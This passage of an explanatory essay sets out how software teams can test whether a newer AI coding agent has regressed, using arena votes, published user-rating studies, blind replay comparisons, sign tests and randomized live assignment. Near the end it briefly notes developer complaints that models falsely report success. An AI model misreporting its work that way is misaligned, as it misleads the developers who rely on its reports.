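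With ten models, these correlations are very imprecise. The true value of the correlation measured as 0.62 could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.9. A completion is also only a few lines long, so the votes are weak evidence about agents that work for an hour.

### Comparisons of whole agents

Cognition's *Wave 14* (2026) introduced Arena Mode in the code editor Windsurf. Two agents with hidden names work on the same request in the developer's own project. She can send the same follow-up messages to both or different ones to each, and then votes. Her votes count toward a personal and a public leaderboard.

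In Cognition's *Windsurf Arena Mode Leaderboard*, based on 40,000 votes cast in a week, Claude Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 by a statistically significant margin. The complaints of February 2026 coincided with Claude Code's move to Opus 4.6, and Vanik began to notice a decline then. Given the votes, the new weights probably did not make most people's results worse. They may still have suited Vanik badly, since his agents worked alone on a compiler for half an hour at a time, while the average Windsurf conversation had three to six turns. The votes also do not measure the effect of Claude Code's own settings.

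Arena Mode votes reflect both quality and speed. A developer can vote for the agent that finishes first without waiting for the other, and GPT-5.2 at low effort beat the same model at medium effort. Cognition wants speed to count, but a team checking whether quality has dropped would need to wait for both results. Cognition's model, SWE 1.5, also did well on the company's leaderboard.

Another method is to assign a model at random to each new conversation and ask the user to rate its work. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) used this method in a study of the open-source agent OpenHands, with 15,000 users and 36,000 sessions. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, yet users rated its work about 7% lower. The benchmark and user ratings differed most for programs written from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19% higher on the benchmark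 but users rated it 18% lower, though there were few ratings for each kind of task.

In the rated conversations, users sent an average of 13.5 messages with GPT-5 and 19.2 with Sonnet 4. Users pushed code in 45% of conversations with GPT-5 and 61% with Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues infer that people gave up on GPT-5 sooner. A language model that read the users' messages found signs of misunderstanding in 18% of conversations with GPT-5 and 28% with Sonnet 4. This seems to contradict their inference, but users who give up early leave fewer complaints to count.

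Only about 5% of the sessions got a rating. To use the rest, the study trained a statistical model to predict ratings from signs such as the user's tone, and estimated average satisfaction as

average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

where λ sets how much weight the predictions get. If the unrated sessions look worse than the rated ones, the estimate goes down. The study reports that this narrowed the margins of error by about 40%, which looks too good. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.29 with real ratings, and by the method's own arithmetic that should narrow the margins by about 4%. Perhaps the model was predicting some ratings it had already seen in training. The finding about GPT-5 is safe either way, because the real ratings alone are enough to make it statistically significant.

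Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, has published similar results since June 2026. It assigns models at random to live agent sessions, and users gave those agents 160,480 tasks in one week, about a quarter of which were writing or debugging code. Arena records signals such as whether the user marks the task as a success, complains, or accepts the agent's fix after correcting it, rather than asking for a comparison.

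Cursor runs two or more versions of its harness side by side on real work, according to Heule and Katz in *Continually improving our agent harness*. It tracks how much of the agent's code is still in the project after fixed periods, and uses a language model to assess from the user's next message whether the user was satisfied. In one experiment, using a more expensive model to summarise long sessions made almost no difference.

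In *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task*, O'Keefe and Volkov compared models on Cursor's live traffic and found that none was best at every kind of work. Fable was strong at debugging, for example, and Opus at database queries.

### A replay test for one team

A team that suspects a regression can run its own blind test on work it has already done. Cursor builds its internal benchmark from real sessions too, according to Epoch AI. For a comparison of two versions, the procedure could be:

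1. Save about 55 past tasks, each with the developer's original request and the repository as it stood before the work began. Choose them by a fixed rule, such as every third task finished in August, because tasks chosen for the new version's failures would favour the old one. Delete the later history from each copy, or the agent may look up the real solution.
2. Fix the dated snapshot of each model, the harness release, the effort setting and the project rules, and turn off automatic updates. If only the model differs, nothing else in the product can explain the result.
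3. Run each version three times on every task, from a clean copy each time. Repeated runs stop one unlucky attempt from deciding a task. Mix the two versions in random order over the same days, so that an overloaded server affects both.
4. Have a colleague remove the version names and put the results side by side in random order. The judge's expectations then can't favour either version.
5. Ask a developer who knows the project to choose the better result or call a tie, and then to say separately whether each one is acceptable.

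Both versions get the same tasks and the same starting code, so harder work and a growing codebase can't explain a difference between them. The judge also sees both results on the same day, so a rise in her standards since last month doesn't favour either version.

A blind comparison should also check whether the developers judging it are consistent. A team can do this by showing some pairs twice with the sides swapped. In *CodeAlignBench* (2025), 30 developers chose between two programs that had both passed the tests, and the study excluded developers who weren't consistent when a task was repeated. Judges can also vote too quickly. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) collected 6,858 votes on websites built by pairs of anonymous agents, and kept only votes from people who had spent at least a minute with the sites.

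A developer has to judge the comparison, because the complaint being tested is that developers like the new version less. Using a language model would cost less, but its ratings can differ from a developer's. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) found no language model that fully reproduced human ratings of code. Arena reports that language models prefer their own responses 70% more often than human judges do. That bias could affect comparisons like the one in Superconductor's *GPT-5.3 Codex vs Opus 4.6*, which describes a replay of the company's own pull requests graded by three models, two of them from the companies whose agents were competing.

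### Changing one thing at a time

The first comparison should use each version as the developers actually received it, with its own model, harness and default effort. A team that had set high effort for both versions in March 2026 would have missed Anthropic's lower default. If the old version wins, further comparisons can look for the cause:

| Compare | If the first one wins |
|---|---|
| Old model and new model, both in the new harness at the same effort | The model is at least part of the cause |
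| Old harness and new harness, both with the new model at the same effort | The harness is at least part of the cause |
| Old default effort and new default effort, with the same model and harness | The default is at least part of the cause |

Models and harnesses are not fully separable, though. Heule and Katz write that OpenAI trains its models to edit files with patches, while Anthropic trains its models to replace strings, and that a model given the unfamiliar tool makes more mistakes. Cursor also adjusts its prompts for individual model versions. A new model may therefore do badly in an old harness only because nobody has adapted the harness to it.

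If the harness caused the regression, the team can look for the release that introduced it. At Codex's pace of about 50 releases a month, testing the middle release and halving the range each time would find it in about six rounds. *Don't Blame the Model* (2026) suggests checking changes to the system prompt or to compaction first, since these are much more likely to cause a regression than changes to plugins.

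The team should also record tokens and running time, as MarginLab does. imec ran the same open-weight model on 64 tasks in two harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. Claude Code used about 445 million tokens and Codex about 330 million, but Claude Code solved only one more task.

### Reading a result of 27 to 13

Suppose the team reduces the three pairs for each task to one verdict. Of 55 tasks, 15 are ties, and in the 40 decisive ones the old version wins 27 times. If the versions were equally good, each decisive task would be like a coin toss. The sign test asks how often 40 tosses would give at least 27 heads:

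p = [C(40,27) + C(40,28) + … + C(40,40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.02

where C(40,27) is the number of ways to choose 27 of the 40 tasks. Each task counts once, however many times the team ran it.

A result this lopsided would happen by chance about once in 50 tries, so the team has fairly good evidence that its judge prefers the old version's work on tasks like these. The probability of a regression also depends on how likely one was before the test, so it is not necessarily 98%. The one-sided test is valid only if the team suspected a decline before it saw any results. Otherwise, the team should double p to 0.04. Repeating the test after every update also causes false alarms, as it does for a daily tracker.

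The size of the preference is much less certain than its direction. The old version won 67.5% of the decisive tasks, but the true share could be anywhere from just over half to about 80%. The result also reflects one judge's taste and is not evidence about other teams' work or the vendor's motives.

The absolute verdicts show whether the preference matters. Suppose the old result was acceptable and the new one wasn't on 11 tasks, and the reverse was true on four. The same test on those 15 tasks gives a p-value of about 0.06. The team would know that its judge prefers the old version, but would have only weak evidence that the new one produces more work she has to reject. If every result had been acceptable, she might just prefer the old version's style.

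Weaker preferences take many more tasks to detect. If s is the share of decisive tasks that the old version would win in the long run, a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs about

n = [(0.82 + 0.84 × √(s(1 − s))) / (s − 0.5)]²

| Old version's true share of wins | Decisive tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 23 |
| 67.5% | 48 |
| 60% | about 150 |
| 55% | about 620 |

With 40 decisive tasks, the team would detect a true preference of 60% only about three times in ten, so a tie doesn't show that a developer imagined the decline.

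### When the old version is gone

Vendors withdraw old snapshots, and some subscription tools never offered a fixed version. In these cases, saved results can replace the old version in the comparison, as they could for MarginLab. A team that is happy with its tool today could run it on 55 saved tasks and store the patches. If the tool seems worse in March, the team runs the same tasks again and has a developer compare the new patches with the stored ones, with the dates hidden. This would show whether the product had become worse, but not which part caused the decline.

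Even a careful team can't always tell what it has tested. In Lansweeper's *Codex vs Claude*, engineers ran the same Codex agent on one small repair job five times through a subscription and five times through the API. The subscription runs averaged 87.6 seconds and the API runs 49.7, but their quality scores, 9.0 and 9.6 out of ten, were too close to separate. The engineers had to throw out their first comparison because a leftover setting had sent the supposed subscription runs through the API. They also requested a faster service for some runs but could not confirm that every call had received it. Three earlier runs had all scored 10 out of 10, while the five that replaced them ranged from 8 to 10.

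Hiding the labels does not help much if the judge recognises a version by its style, such as long comments or a list at the end of every reply. The colleague who prepares the results can run both patches through the same code formatter and withhold the closing messages until the judge has chosen a patch. The judge should then assess the messages separately, because some developers complain that models falsely report success.

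Asking the judge to guess the versions is a poor check on this. If she believes that the new version is worse, she will call every result she judges worse "new", and in the example she would be right 27 times out of 40 without recognising anything. A better check is to ask someone with no opinion about the two versions.

Replays also can't reproduce the whole conversation, because a developer's second message usually responds to what the old version did and may make no sense as a reply to the new one. If the team sends only the first message, it can't see how well either version responds to correction. Superconductor had a model write a specification from each finished pull request. That gives the agents enough to work with, but the specification may fill in details that the developer's original request left out, so the team can't tell which agent would have asked about them. The team could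 have a developer answer questions during the replay, as long as both versions get the same information.

The 330 runs would cost $660 to $990 at MarginLab's estimate of $2 to $3 per task. Judging 165 pairs at ten minutes each would take 27.5 hours, and the judge's time may cost more than the runs. Running each version once per task would cut the judging to about nine hours. A team short of time would do better to add tasks than to repeat runs.

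### Random assignment of live tasks

A team that can still run both versions could also test them on current work. A developer writes down each task before she starts. A script then picks the old or the new version at random and hides which one it chose, and she works as usual. At the end she says whether the result is acceptable, and the script records how often she interrupted the agent and how much of its code is still in the codebase two weeks later.

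Unlike a replay, a test on live work includes vague requests, corrections, lunch breaks and compaction, so it could have caught the caching bug of March 2026. Random assignment also avoids the main weakness of the log audit, which compared February's work with March's. Both versions get the same mix of easy and hard tasks, apart from chance differences, even if the work changes during the test.

This comparison needs a larger sample because no task is done by both versions. Suppose developers accept 75% of the old version's results and 60% of the new one's. The team would need about 150 tasks with each version to detect the difference reliably, according to the formula for comparing two pass rates. Five developers who each finish four tasks a day would take three weeks.

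In METR's experiments, some developers were less likely to finish a task when the coin flip assigned them to work without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers would probably object less to using an older version of the same tool than to having no AI, but the team should still count every task under the version the script chose, including abandoned tasks. If a developer switches versions halfway through a hard task and the team counts it under the second, the first version's failure is left out of its results.

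Tasks in the same project also affect each other. If the new version writes messy code on Monday, the old version may have to work with it on Tuesday, and the difference between them will look smaller than it is. The team could avoid this by assigning whole projects or whole developers instead of tasks. METR is considering assignment by developer in its own research, but warns that it makes effects harder to detect. A team of five developers would have only five units to compare, so it would have to choose between measuring the effect on single tasks precisely and measuring the damage that builds up very roughly.
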